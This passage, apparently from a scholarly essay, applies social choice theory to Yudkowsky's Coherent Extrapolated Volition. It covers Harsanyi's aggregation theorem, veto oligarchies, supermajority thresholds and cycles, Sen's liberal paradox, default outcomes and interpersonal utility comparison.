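2. If we mix two lotteries with probabilities *t* and 1 − *t*, the new point lies on the straight line between the old points *v* and *w*. Since the group's own expected utility is also an average, *f*(*tv* + (1 − *t*)*w*) = *t f*(*v*) + (1 − *t*)*f*(*w*).
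3. The points form a convex set, which means that it contains the whole line between any two of its members. A function that averages in this way along every such line must have the form *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ + *b*. For Ana and Ben, its graph is a flat, tilted surface above the triangle, and the two weights are its slopes.

The stronger Pareto conditions determine the signs of the weights. If only Ana cares about some matter, giving her the lottery she prefers raises her utility and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The group's utility changes by her weight times her gain, and strong Pareto requires this change to be an improvement, so her weight is positive. For cases where people have no such private matters, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, use the fact that the changes everyone weakly favours form a cone. The group must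 weakly favour all of these changes, so by a standard duality theorem its utility function is a sum of individual utility functions with nonnegative weights, plus a constant.

The full running example has three people but only three outcomes, too few for everyone to have a private matter, so many sets of weights give the same preferences. If Ana's weight is 30, Ben's 35 and Chloe's 46, all three outcomes score 53. We can therefore add these numbers to any weights without changing any choice, so weights of 31, 36 and 47 are equivalent to equal weights.

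In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) describe a case in which one person's utility is the sum of two other people's. Equal weights for all three then produce the same group preferences as a weight of 3 for that person and −1 for each of the others. So a person's weight alone doesn't measure how much the group cares about them. Similarly, if extrapolation left a million people with identical wishes, only the total of their weights would affect the group's preferences.

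### Why there is no conflict with Arrow

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a single profile of individual preferences. It implies that some weighted sum of individual utilities represents the group's preferences, but it does not restrict how the weights would change if people wanted different things. Arrow's independence condition is such a restriction, and Harsanyi did not impose it.

Harsanyi's theorem is about one profile, but that alone does not avoid impossibility, since Parks and Pollak proved impossibility theorems for that case too. Their theorems assume neutrality, which a weighted sum generally violates because it takes account of how large people's gains and losses are.

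In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) applied the theorem to many profiles at once. He considered rules whose inputs are utility functions and required the group's preference between two lotteries to depend only on everyone's utilities for those two. Together with Pareto indifference and the expected-utility axioms, this requirement implies that the same weights apply in every profile. This answers Sen's complaint that the weights in Harsanyi's version could vary with the utilities they were meant to combine. Equal weights require a further condition, that exchanging two people's utility functions makes no difference.

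With fixed weights, however, rescaling Ben's utilities changes his influence but not his preferences. Mongin shows that if the group's ranking must not depend on the zero and unit of anyone's utility scale, strong Pareto and the independence condition again produce a dictator. So lotteries alone do not avoid Arrow's result. One must also either let the weights vary from profile to profile or give everyone's utilities a common unit.

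For CEV, the theorem determines the form of the rule but not the weights, which are its most controversial part. The programmers have to specify how the AI should find the weights before they know anyone's extrapolated volition. Later work on comparing strength of preference between people suggests several ways to set the weights.

### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi presented his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe how people choose among lotteries, and that Harsanyi had not shown that they also measure well-being. In Sen's view, Harsanyi had primarily proved a representation theorem, a result about how one can describe certain preferences in numbers.

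The economist John Weymark strengthened the point in 1991. The axioms constrain only the group's preferences between lotteries, and adding up expected utilities is one convenient way among many to describe those preferences. For example, if we replaced everyone's utility numbers with their cubes, the group would maximise a weighted sum of cube roots and make the same choices as before. The plain sum therefore has no special significance unless there is some reason to prefer the original numbers.

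Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of well-being each, and in another, one has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is 10 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the sum of utilities is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. A group that maximised this sum would satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions, but it would give priority to people who are badly off.

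Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by adding a utilitarian observer to the theorem, who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's well-being, measured without reference to risk. They assume that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The observer therefore ranks riskless outcomes both by the sum of well-being and by a weighted sum of these utilities. If people's well-being can vary sufficiently independently, the two rankings can agree only if each person's well-being is itself a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being, though perhaps with unequal weights.

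The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the ranking can be extended. If Chloe's dislike of gambling does make her utilities differ from her well-being, no extension of the utilitarian ranking satisfies both the axioms and Pareto indifference, so a utilitarian has to give up one of them. Fleurbaey and Mongin consider it inconsistent for someone like Harsanyi, who imposes these conditions on every observer, to exempt the utilitarian. That is a good reply to a critic who accepts the conditions. But a critic who is more confident that utilities and well-being differ than that the conditions are right can treat the result as a reason to reject Pareto indifference for lotteries.

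Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi differently. She doubts that "well-being" had a precise numerical meaning before decision theory. She compares this to asking whether a box "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone knows what it means for one box to be bigger, but the question has no answer until we decide whether "twice as big" refers to the box's side, face or volume. Similarly, earlier utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but their usage may not have settled whether one improvement was twice as large as another. If it had not, Harsanyi could use lotteries to define the size of an improvement without changing what utilitarians were talking about. On that definition he proved a version of utilitarianism, though Greaves concedes that it is only the weighted version.

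Her defence works if the meaning was not already fixed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list other ways to fix it, such as counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, or asking how many years in one state are worth a year in another. Choice among lotteries is then one possible definition, and preferring it still requires an argument.

None of these authors discusses CEV, but the dispute affects it in practice, because the coherence rule measures strength by emotion and settled philosophy, not by attitudes to gambling. Suppose that Chloe's lottery choices place *x* halfway between *y* and *z*, as in the table, but the strength of her feelings places it only a quarter of the way up. In a decision that affects only her, she prefers *x* for certain to a gamble with a 45% chance of *z* and a 55% chance of *y*, because 0.5 is more than 0.45. An AI that maximises the expected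 strength of feeling would override her preference and choose the gamble, because 0.45 is more than 0.25.

Harsanyi's theorem shows that the problem is general. An AI that satisfies the axioms and never overrides unanimous preferences about risk has to use a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The strength of people's emotions could still help determine the weights, but this is a smaller role than Yudkowsky gave it.

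### Coin tosses and equality

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the axioms themselves. In a version of his example, Ana and Ben equally need a single dose of medicine that cannot be divided. Whoever gets it has utility 1 and the other has utility 0. With equal weights, the total is 1 whoever gets the dose. If the group tosses a fair coin for it, the expected total is also 1, so the group must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the dose to Ana. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

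Changing the weights does not help, since the value of the toss is always the average of the values of the two outcomes and can't exceed both. Preferring the toss conflicts with lottery independence, which implies that a group indifferent between Ana's having the dose and Ben's having it should also be indifferent between either outcome and the toss. Diamond accepted this reasoning for a person choosing on their own behalf, but not for a society choosing among its members.

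Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists do not have the "special exemption from Bayesian rationality" mentioned in his article's title. He thought someone who decides for others should meet higher standards of rationality than someone who decides for themselves. He was mostly reasserting the axiom, and did little to explain why the coin toss seems fairer.

A more conciliatory reply is to describe the outcomes in more detail. If Ben minds losing a fair toss less than being passed over, then "Ana gets the dose after a toss" and "Ana gets the dose by decree" are different outcomes with different utilities. This reply suits CEV because the extrapolated volitions can determine whether fair procedures matter. But if people count every difference in procedure as a difference in outcome, the axiom no longer excludes much.

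An example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof shows a related difficulty with the Pareto condition for lotteries. Ann and Bob each hope for a favourite fruit and would otherwise get a coconut. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their favourite or both get coconuts. In the other, the toss decides which one of them gets their favourite. Each has a 50% chance of their favourite in either lottery and so is indifferent between them, and the condition requires the group to be indifferent too. Greaves notes that someone who thinks equality of well-being is valuable in itself has reason to reject this.

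In CEV, one lottery might give a 50% chance that everyone flourishes and a 50% chance that nobody does, while the other guarantees that a randomly chosen half of humankind flourishes. If people cared only about their own lives, they would be indifferent between the two, so the AI would have to be indifferent as well. But most people presumably prefer one of these futures, in which case Pareto indifference does not apply.

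### Preferences with gaps

The coherence step gives up completeness, so it needs a version of Harsanyi's theorem that does not assume completeness. Danan and colleagues prove one in which a set of utility functions, instead of a single function, represents an incomplete preference. One lottery is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

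If each person's preferences are complete but the group's need not be, the group's set of utility functions consists of weighted sums of the members' utilities. If only one choice of weights is allowed, the group ranks every pair of lotteries. If all weights of zero or more are allowed, the group ranks one lottery above another only when nobody objects. A limited range of weights between these extremes leaves some pairs unranked.

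Danan and colleagues' theorem also allows individual preferences to be incomplete. They note that people may be unable to decide, or an observer may know their preferences only in part. These cases resemble muddle and spread, although a muddled person in Yudkowsky's sense contradicts themselves, which is worse than being undecided. Suppose Ben is undecided between two utility functions. The group's preference may then give his first function a weight of a quarter and his second a weight of three quarters. Such a group never overrides unanimity, but an AI copying it could not settle Ben's weight before his wishes, because the two depend on each other.

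*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) also drops continuity. The paper's example is a person who values fame and love infinitely more than money, so that money only breaks ties. Describing these preferences takes a list of several numbers instead of an ordinary utility function. The generalisation is useful for CEV because an extrapolated volition with "settled philosophy" might include absolute priorities of this kind.

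McCarthy and colleagues keep transitivity, lottery independence and the Pareto conditions. They add, roughly, that if one person cannot compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, the group should treat them as incomparable too. In a finite population, the group's preference is then still a sum of individual utilities. But without completeness, the group no longer has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Utilities can be lists of numbers, and if each person's utility occupies its own place in the list, adding them only puts everyone's numbers side by side. One list ranks above another only if it is at least as high in every place and higher in some, so the group prefers an option only when everyone finds it at least as good and someone finds it better.

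### Completing unanimity means choosing weights

If a group ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when all its members do, its preferences satisfy transitivity and lottery independence, but not completeness. For example, Ana and Ben agree that *y* is better than *z* but disagree about *x* and *z*. Both still prefer a lottery with a 70% chance of *x* and a 30% chance of *y* to having *z* for certain. Unanimity over lotteries can therefore settle somewhat more comparisons than unanimity over outcomes, but most remain open.

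Now suppose the designers want to fill the gaps without overriding any unanimous preference, and to satisfy all four axioms. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the result follows a weighted sum. Conversely, any set of positive weights gives a complete preference that respects unanimity. To complete unanimity in this way is therefore to choose weights, and nothing in the unanimous preferences favours one choice over another. For Ana and Ben, with weights that add up to 1, there are three possibilities apart from ties at the boundaries:

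| Ana's weight | Group ranking |
|---|---|
| below 1/6 | *y*, *z*, *x* |
| between 1/6 and 5/7 | *y*, *x*, *z* |
| above 5/7 | *x*, *y*, *z* |

All three rankings put *y* above *z*, as both people do. The boundaries depend on the convention that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, so even the middle of the range may not be fair.

With Chloe included, a strict unanimity rule can't guide the choice, even if the AI may offer the three people gambles. The weights 30, 35 and 46 give every outcome, and hence every lottery, a score of 53. A lottery that was better than another for Ana, Ben or Chloe and worse for nobody would have a higher score, so no such lottery exists. The choice therefore depends entirely on the weights, and small changes in them can matter a great deal. Starting from 30, 35 and 46, adding 1 to any one person's weight makes the group's ranking exactly the same as that person's.

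Harsanyi drew a similar conclusion about people who make moral judgements. In a passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote from the 1955 article, he argued that a rational person must act "as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility", even without enough information to make them objectively. Likewise, an AI whose preferences satisfy the four axioms and strong Pareto will behave as if someone had assigned a weight to each person, whether or not its programmers meant to assign any. Alex Mennen later applied the theorem to Friendly AI in a similar way.

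CEV can avoid choosing exact weights by leaving questions open, and the theorem without completeness shows how to do this consistently. Suppose the designers think that Ana, Ben and Chloe should count about equally, and allow each weight to be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. With any weights in this range, *x* and *y* both beat *z*, but the order of *x* and *y* depends on the weights. The AI can therefore rule out *z* and leave the choice between *x* and *y* to people.

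A weighted balance with equal weights and a required lead of 0.2 gives the same verdicts on these outcomes, but it violates lottery independence. The lead of *x* over *z* is 0.3, so the AI prefers *x*. If we mix a 50% chance of *y* into both, the lead shrinks to 0.15 and the AI no longer has a preference, even though the two gambles still differ only in whether they include *x* or *z*. With a range of weights, mixing shrinks every lead in the same proportion, so it never changes which side is ahead.

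## 1969 to 1988: rules that act only where people agree

The unanimity and threshold readings of the coherence rule use only the order of people's preferences, so they don't need weights or a common scale for how strong those preferences are. But under these readings, the group no longer ranks all the options. Between 1969 and 1988, economists and philosophers worked out what a group gains by relaxing Arrow's demand for a complete and transitive ranking, and what power its members then have over one another.

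### Vetoes in place of a dictator

In 1969, Sen separated two parts of transitivity. If a group prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it seems reasonable that it should prefer *x* to *z*. It is less clear that indifference should carry over too. Someone who can't taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee may be indifferent to each added grain, yet still prefer a sweet cup to a bitter one. Economists call a preference quasi-transitive if strict preference carries over but indifference may not.

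Under Sen's Pareto extension rule, the group prefers one outcome to another if nobody ranks it lower and at least one person ranks it higher. Every other pair is a tie. If the group is only Ana and Chloe, the rule treats their disagreements about *z* as ties, which quasi-transitivity allows but full transitivity does not. When Ben joins, all three outcomes are tied. Sen proved that the rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except full transitivity, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not think people would generally find it attractive.

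Quasi-transitivity also preserves one practical advantage of a full ranking. In 1973 Charles Plott studied groups that divide the options into batches, choose from each batch, and then choose among the winners. He showed that if the group's preference is complete and quasi-transitive, the final choice does not depend on how the group divides the options. Majority voting does not guarantee this, so an AI that followed it could end with *x* or *y* depending on the order of the stages.

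The philosopher Allan Gibbard discovered the drawback almost immediately. He wrote his paper for a graduate seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Sen taught in 1968–69, according to Weymark's *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard’s Harvard Seminar Paper* (2014), but he did not publish the argument until 45 years later, in two versions. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014) answers Frederic Schick, who had proposed to escape Arrow's theorem by letting group indifference be intransitive. Gibbard proves that every rule that does this and keeps Arrow's remaining conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy". Under such a rule, a unique set of people, the oligarchs, carry any issue on which they all agree, and the group is indifferent on any issue that divides them. If there is only one oligarch, that person is a dictator. The name recalls the Polish parliament of the 17th and 18th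 centuries, where a single member could block legislation.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a short proof. Like the proof of Arrow's theorem, it starts from the smallest decisive coalition, which gets its way whenever its members all agree. Suppose that some members prefer *a* to *b* and others do not, and that the group prefers *b* to *a*. By independence, we may place a third outcome *c* anywhere in people's rankings without affecting this, as long as nobody changes their mind about *a* and *b*:

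- Members who prefer *a* to *b* put *c* between the two.
- The other members put *c* below both.
- Everyone outside the coalition puts *c* on top.

All the members now prefer *a* to *c*, so the group does too. Since the group also prefers *b* to *a*, it must prefer *b* to *c*. But the only people who prefer *b* to *c* are the members who did not prefer *a* to *b*. Because they prevail against everyone else, the first step of Arrow's proof makes them decisive, which contradicts the assumption that no smaller coalition is decisive. The group therefore cannot prefer *b* to *a* while any member of the coalition prefers *a* to *b*, so each member has a veto.

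In the other paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard calls such an oligarchy "vastly unsatisfactory" and attributes the problem mainly to two conditions. Independence requires the group to ignore preferences about unavailable outcomes, and fixity requires it to apply the same group preference whatever outcomes are available. An AI could give up fixity, for instance by scoring outcomes according to their places in people's rankings and counting only the outcomes it can bring about. Its choice between *x* and *y* might then change when *z* became possible, so any invention that made a new future possible could overturn earlier decisions.

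### Unanimity as the only fair rule

A tie between *x* and *z* suggests that the AI may pick either, but if it cannot rank them, Yudkowsky would have it leave the matter open. Weymark's own theorem covers the second case, because it keeps full transitivity and gives up completeness instead.

The proof hardly changes. If the group only ranks *b* at least as high as *a*, full transitivity still implies that it prefers *b* to *c*, and the same contradiction follows. So if an oligarch prefers *a*, the group can neither prefer *b* nor declare a tie. When two oligarchs disagree about a pair, the group leaves it unranked.

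Neither theorem determines who the oligarchs are. Weymark adds anonymity, the condition that exchanging two people's rankings does not change the result. The oligarchy must then contain everyone. If the rule also satisfies strong Pareto, it ranks one outcome at least as high as another exactly when every person does.

No source applies this result to CEV, but it bears directly on the strictest reading of the coherence step. Yudkowsky rejected unanimity as unrealistic, but he also wanted everyone to count equally, which is the anonymity condition. Weymark's theorem implies that no milder anonymous rule satisfies independence and strong Pareto, handles every profile, and produces transitive preferences. Under any rule that meets all these conditions, a single objection among eight billion people prevents a group preference. Weymark notes that his results still hold when the rule can use the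 exact gaps on each person's own utility scale, as long as utilities cannot be compared between people.

He also describes a trade-off between sharing power and reaching decisions. A dictator leaves almost nothing unranked, and a larger oligarchy leaves more unranked because its members have more chances to disagree. If all of humankind were the oligarchy, a rough calculation suggests that it would rank very little. Suppose each of eight billion volitions has a one-in-a-billion chance of opposing some proposal, independently of the others. The probability that none opposes it is then about 1 in 3,000. For an even chance of unanimity, each volition's chance of opposing the proposal must be below about 1 in 11 billion.

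Extrapolated volitions would not be independent, because people would have "grown up farther together", and shared reasons could make them agree far more often than if they were independent. But independent mistakes by the AI would have the same effect as independent objections. If it misread one person in a billion on each question, it would find opponents to nearly everything.

The form of unanimity matters too. Yudkowsky worried that the volitions of infants, or of people with Alzheimer's disease, might lack the complexity to want what others would call a rescue. If everyone must actively want a change, one indifferent infant can block it. Under strong Pareto, only active opposition can block a change.

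### Excluding only cycles

Acyclicity is a weaker requirement than quasi-transitivity and rules out only cycles of strict preference. That is enough for a group to find an outcome that no other outcome beats. The group can still prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* while being indifferent between *x* and *z*.

Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that someone still has a veto if the rule is sufficiently sensitive to changes of opinion. According to *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977), the result assumes the Pareto condition, independence and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if the group ranks *x* and *y* equally, and one person then moves *x* up relative to *y* while nobody moves it down, the group must now prefer *x*. Under these assumptions, there is someone with a veto, meaning that whenever that person prefers one outcome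 to another, the group cannot prefer the second to the first.

Positive responsiveness is a natural condition for majority voting, where one changed vote breaks a tie. It does not suit a rule with a high threshold, because the group can stay undecided even when millions of people change their minds. The theorem therefore does not rule out the supermajority reading.

Blair and Pollak (1982) come closer to it because they do not assume this condition. They assume acyclicity and Arrow's other requirements, including a result for every profile, and show that when there are more outcomes than people, someone must be able to veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of outcomes grows without limit, the share of all pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100%. If the rule treats people alike, everyone can veto whatever one person can, so with enough outcomes the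 rule is close to unanimity.

This can matter even with eight billion people, because 33 independent yes-or-no questions about the future define more than eight billion outcomes.

### How high a threshold must be

Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*, examined the thresholds that avoid cycles. The limit of (*m* − 1)/*m* for *m* outcomes also has a form that counts people. Suppose that *n* people vote and that the group prefers one outcome to another when at least *q* of them do, so that it can override *n* − *q* objectors. A cycle is then possible only if

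*m*(*n* − *q*) ≥ *n*,

and whenever this holds, some profile produces one. For eight billion people, the results are:

| Objectors the rule can override | Cycles become possible with |
|---|---|
| 400 million (5%) | 20 outcomes |
| 80 million (1%) | 100 outcomes |
| 1 million | 8,000 outcomes |
| 1 | 8 billion outcomes |

In such a cycle, twenty equal blocs of people rank twenty outcomes in the same circular order, each starting from a different outcome. If the outcomes are numbered in that order, an AI with a 95% threshold would move from 20 to 19, then to 18, and so on down to 1, and then back to 20. Over the full cycle, each person moves up one place in their own ranking nineteen times and falls once from their best outcome to their worst. Under the threshold, that fall counts as one objection, with the same weight as each one-place gain.

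Even without a cycle, a series of permitted steps can lead to a change that the threshold forbids as a single step. Suppose there are four people and a threshold of three. Two rank the outcomes *x*, *y*, *z*, the third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*, and the fourth ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. Three of them prefer *y* to *z*, and three prefer *x* to *y*, but only two prefer *x* to *z*. An AI that starts at *z* is therefore not allowed to move directly to *x*, but it can move to *y* and then to *x*. Designers would have to decide whether each step must meet the threshold against the previous outcome, the original one, or both.

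Some voting methods repair cycles in group preferences. Okumura (2023), in *Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules*, modifies cyclic group preferences and shows that one can then generally find complete rankings, without ties, that respect the modified preferences whatever the supermajority threshold. These rankings are closely related to the results of methods such as ranked pairs, which accepts the best-supported preferences first and skips any that would complete a cycle.

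If the twenty blocs differ slightly in size, ranked pairs can select the largest bloc's own ranking. Suppose that this bloc has 5.1% of the population, the others have slightly less than 5% each, and the threshold is 94%. The link that the largest bloc opposes has the least support, so the method skips it. The remaining links form that bloc's ranking. Each link has about 95% support, but nearly 95% of people would have chosen a different ranking.

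In 1979 Joseph Greenberg extended the analysis to outcomes that vary continuously, such as levels of spending. Suppose that *d* quantities can vary within limits, and that nobody ranks a compromise between two outcomes below both of them. A threshold above *d*/(*d* + 1) then guarantees that some outcome is unbeaten. For two quantities the threshold is two thirds, and for nineteen it is again 95%. The future of humankind can vary in many more than nineteen ways, so for practical purposes this condition also amounts to unanimity.

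### The 64% rule

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff reached a far more encouraging figure in 1988. They showed that a threshold of 64% excludes cycles, with any number of outcomes and dimensions, if people's preferences have a suitable pattern. In the simplest version, every outcome is a point in space, and each person has a favourite point and prefers outcomes nearer to it. The density of favourite points halfway between any two places must also be at least the average of the densities at those two places. Humanity may then thin out towards the edges, but it cannot form separate clusters with few people between them.

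When people choose between two outcomes, a straight boundary halfway between the outcomes separates the two camps. Under the density assumption, whichever camp's side contains the average of everyone's favourite points has at least 1/*e*, or about 36.8%, of the people. The side of any camp with more than 63.2% of the people must therefore contain the average point. It follows that someone whose favourite was the average point would agree with every 64% majority. If those majorities formed a cycle, this person's preferences would too, which is impossible when they depend only on distance. The average point is also unbeaten, because a 64% majority for another outcome would need the agreement of this person, who prefers the average point.

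The theorem needs its density assumption. If a population splits into three equal blocs with the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe, two thirds of the people support each link in the cycle, which is more than 64%. The theorem does not cover this case because the blocs form three separate clusters, which violates the assumption.

For CEV, the assumption concerns people's wishes after extrapolation, which may be distributed differently from their present ones. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people fell into "the niceness attractor" when the AI extrapolated them. An attractor here is a state that many different starting points lead to. A process with several attractors would gather people into clusters even if their original wishes were evenly spread. If there were only one attractor, almost any threshold would do. The 64% rule is most useful when extrapolation leaves people with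 different views that don't form clusters, unlike in Yudkowsky's example, where a bloc of 80% faces a bloc of 20%.

### Agreement against private choice

Sen showed in 1970 that acting on unanimous wishes can conflict with letting each person decide a private matter. In his example, at most one of two men, whom later authors call Prude and Lewd, will read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel.

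Prude would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather do so himself than leave Lewd to enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, for the sake of Prude's education, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread. Suppose that each man may decide whether he himself reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does:

- Prude's private choice makes "nobody reads it" better than "Prude reads it".
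- Lewd's private choice makes "Lewd reads it" better than "nobody reads it".
- Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto condition the group does too.

These three preferences form a cycle. Sen proved in general that no rule can work for every profile of individual preferences, respect unanimity, let at least two people each decide at least one pair of outcomes, and always avoid cycles. The proof assumes neither independence nor completeness. An AI cannot avoid the cycle by leaving contested pairs unranked, because private choice and unanimity already rank all three pairs.

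The pure unanimity rule avoids the paradox by giving nobody a private domain. It ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it" and does not rank "nobody reads it" against either. If Lewd is about to read the book, an AI that follows the rule has a reason to give it to Prude instead. Both men prefer that, although Prude would not read the book if the choice were his alone.

Yudkowsky discussed private domains with Christian Rovner, whose questions he printed at the end of the 2004 essay. Rovner disliked that 80% of humanity might disenfranchise the rest. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who perceive one, so the AI may not protect the right if most extrapolated people do not perceive it. He asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's perception of a right to have power over him. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered. Yudkowsky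 objected that this would build an individual procedure into the AI's structure. He argued that people can vote to move from a collective procedure to an individual one but could not move back.

Rovner worried about majorities, but Sen's theorem shows that requiring stricter agreement would not have removed the difficulty. A rule that never acts over anyone's objection can still override a private choice if it also acts on every unanimous wish. Rovner would have needed to say whether private choices or unanimous wishes take priority. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights take priority because they remove some options before the group chooses. On this view, the AI may not consider giving Prude the book, even if both men would like the result.

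Gibbard proposed in the same year that people may waive a right when using it would lead to an outcome they like less. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd can use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore has reason to waive his right and read the book himself. This restores consistency and respects the unanimous preference, but an AI that waived rights on people's behalf would need to be confident about what those people would do.

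The paradox also depends on preferences about other people's lives. If each man cared only about his own reading, they would have no reason to exchange private choices. Extrapolation might remove such interest in others, but Yudkowsky gave some reason to doubt it. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest "nonconsensual touch". He abandoned that view partly because he thought eliminating such effects would destroy much of human nature, including parts worth keeping. He guessed that people would give the successor to the initial dynamic a bill of rights. They would then have to decide what happens when a right conflicts with something everybody wants.

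### What happens when the AI does nothing

The vetoes in these theorems are vetoes over the group's preference, not over what happens. Under unanimity Ana, Ben and Chloe have equal power to stop the AI from preferring one outcome to another. If the AI then does nothing, the result depends on where they started:

| Outcome without the AI | Two people would rather have | Who blocks the change |
|---|---|---|
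| *x* | *z* (Ben and Chloe) | Ana |
| *y* | *x* (Ana and Chloe) | Ben |
| *z* | *y* (Ana and Ben) | Chloe |

In each case, the person whose favourite is the default keeps it against the wishes of the other two, so the default favours that person even though the rule treats everyone alike. A threshold has the same bias in a weaker form. If the AI needs 95% support to act, slightly more than 5% of people can keep the default against the wishes of everyone else.

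Such a bias may be deliberate. Criminal courts favour acquittal because convicting an innocent person seems worse than releasing a guilty one. Civil courts, where a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, usually decide on the balance of probabilities. Yudkowsky's advice that the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes'" resembles the criminal standard, and it makes sense if mistaken action would be worse than mistaken inaction. Whether it would be worse depends on what happens by default.

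Yudkowsky did not think the default was good. He wrote that the Earth was "currently" due to vanish "in a puff of tiny smiley faces" because of someone else's badly designed AI. He also claimed that the programmers could stop at any time before they set their own AI irrevocably in motion, and humanity would be "no worse off than before". Together, these claims mean that stopping could still leave humanity facing extinction.

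Suppose that this disaster is the default for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and that each of them considers it worse than *x*, *y* and *z*. They all agree that the AI should prevent it, but they disagree about how to rank any two of the alternatives. Unanimity therefore allows the AI to prevent the disaster but doesn't determine which alternative it should choose. If the AI refuses to choose between alternatives that they rank differently, it lets the disaster happen.

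Weymark observes that if nobody is indifferent between any outcomes, the same outcomes are unbeaten whether the group treats disagreements as ties or leaves them unranked. In this case *x*, *y* and *z* are unbeaten under both rules, and the disaster is not. The designers could therefore instruct the AI always to pick an unbeaten outcome. That would prevent the disaster, but the AI would need something other than unanimity to choose among the three. A lottery giving each of the three an equal chance would give Ana an expected utility of about 0.53, Ben 0.4 and Chloe 0.5. Everyone prefers this to the disaster, but each would rather have their own favourite for certain, so they don't unanimously support the lottery over any of the three.

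Yudkowsky usually had something less drastic in mind, in which the AI leaves options open and waits for people to decide. The default is then whatever people would do by themselves. They might bargain their way to an outcome they all accept, or the strongest might impose one. The result depends on existing institutions and on who is powerful, so leaving the decision to humanity does not give everyone an equal part in it.

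It may also be unclear what doing nothing means once the AI has begun to act. If people agreed to let it prevent wars for ten years and then stopped agreeing, doing nothing could mean continuing the ban or ending it. Continuing it would give its supporters what they want without further consensus, and ending it would do the same for its opponents. A rule that acts only on agreement has to specify in advance which default applies.

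The distinction between preventing and steering raises a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky mentions ageing as a background rule of the present world, and he would prefer the opposite rule. Ending ageing could count as preventing many individual deaths, and preventing each one seems to require little consensus. It could also count as steering humanity into a world with different rules, which requires a great deal of consensus. His test depends on what share of possible futures an action removes, so the AI would need a way to measure futures before it could tell how much agreement to require.

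The designers might lower the threshold when people regard the default as very bad. That would allow quick action against a disaster while protecting a tolerable status quo from hasty changes. But the AI would have to know how bad the default is for each person and how to compare one person's loss with another's, which it cannot learn from a count of supporters and opponents.

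## 1970 onward: comparing strength of preference between people

A rule that weighs strength of preference needs a common scale, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities do not provide one. Doubling one person's utilities changes none of that person's preferences, including those over lotteries, but it can change which option has the highest sum. In the running example, the sums are 1.5 for *x*, 1.6 for *y* and 1.2 for *z*, so *y* wins. If we double Ana's numbers, the sums become 2.5, 2.2 and 1.2, and *x* wins. If we double Chloe's instead, they become 2, 1.6 and 2.2, and *z* wins.

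Much smaller changes can be enough to change the winner. Multiplying Ana's numbers by more than 1.25 makes *x* win, and so does multiplying Ben's by less than 0.9. Multiplying Chloe's by between 1.2 and 1.6 also makes *x* win, and anything higher makes *z* win. If an AI's estimate of how the three scales compare could be off by a quarter, it could not tell whether to choose *x* or *y*.

Arrow wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen asked instead how much comparison each kind of social choice rule needs.

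### What the numbers may mean

Sen's rules take a list of utility functions as their input. He classified the information in such a list by asking which changes to the numbers leave it the same. For instance, if only the order of each person's preferences is meaningful, we may stretch Ana's scale unevenly as long as *x* stays above *y* and *y* above *z*, and the group's ranking must not change as a result. Sen and the economists who followed him distinguished several cases:

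| What is meaningful | Changes that must not matter | What a rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Order of each person's preferences | A different increasing function for each person | Follow a dictator |
| Gaps on each person's own scale | A different zero and unit for each person | Follow a dictator |
| Levels compared between people | The same increasing function for everyone | Favour whoever is worst off |
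| Gaps compared between people | A different zero for each person, but one shared unit | Add up utilities |
| Both levels and gaps compared | One shared zero and one shared unit | Either of the last two |

The last column assumes that the rule meets Arrow's other conditions, including independence.

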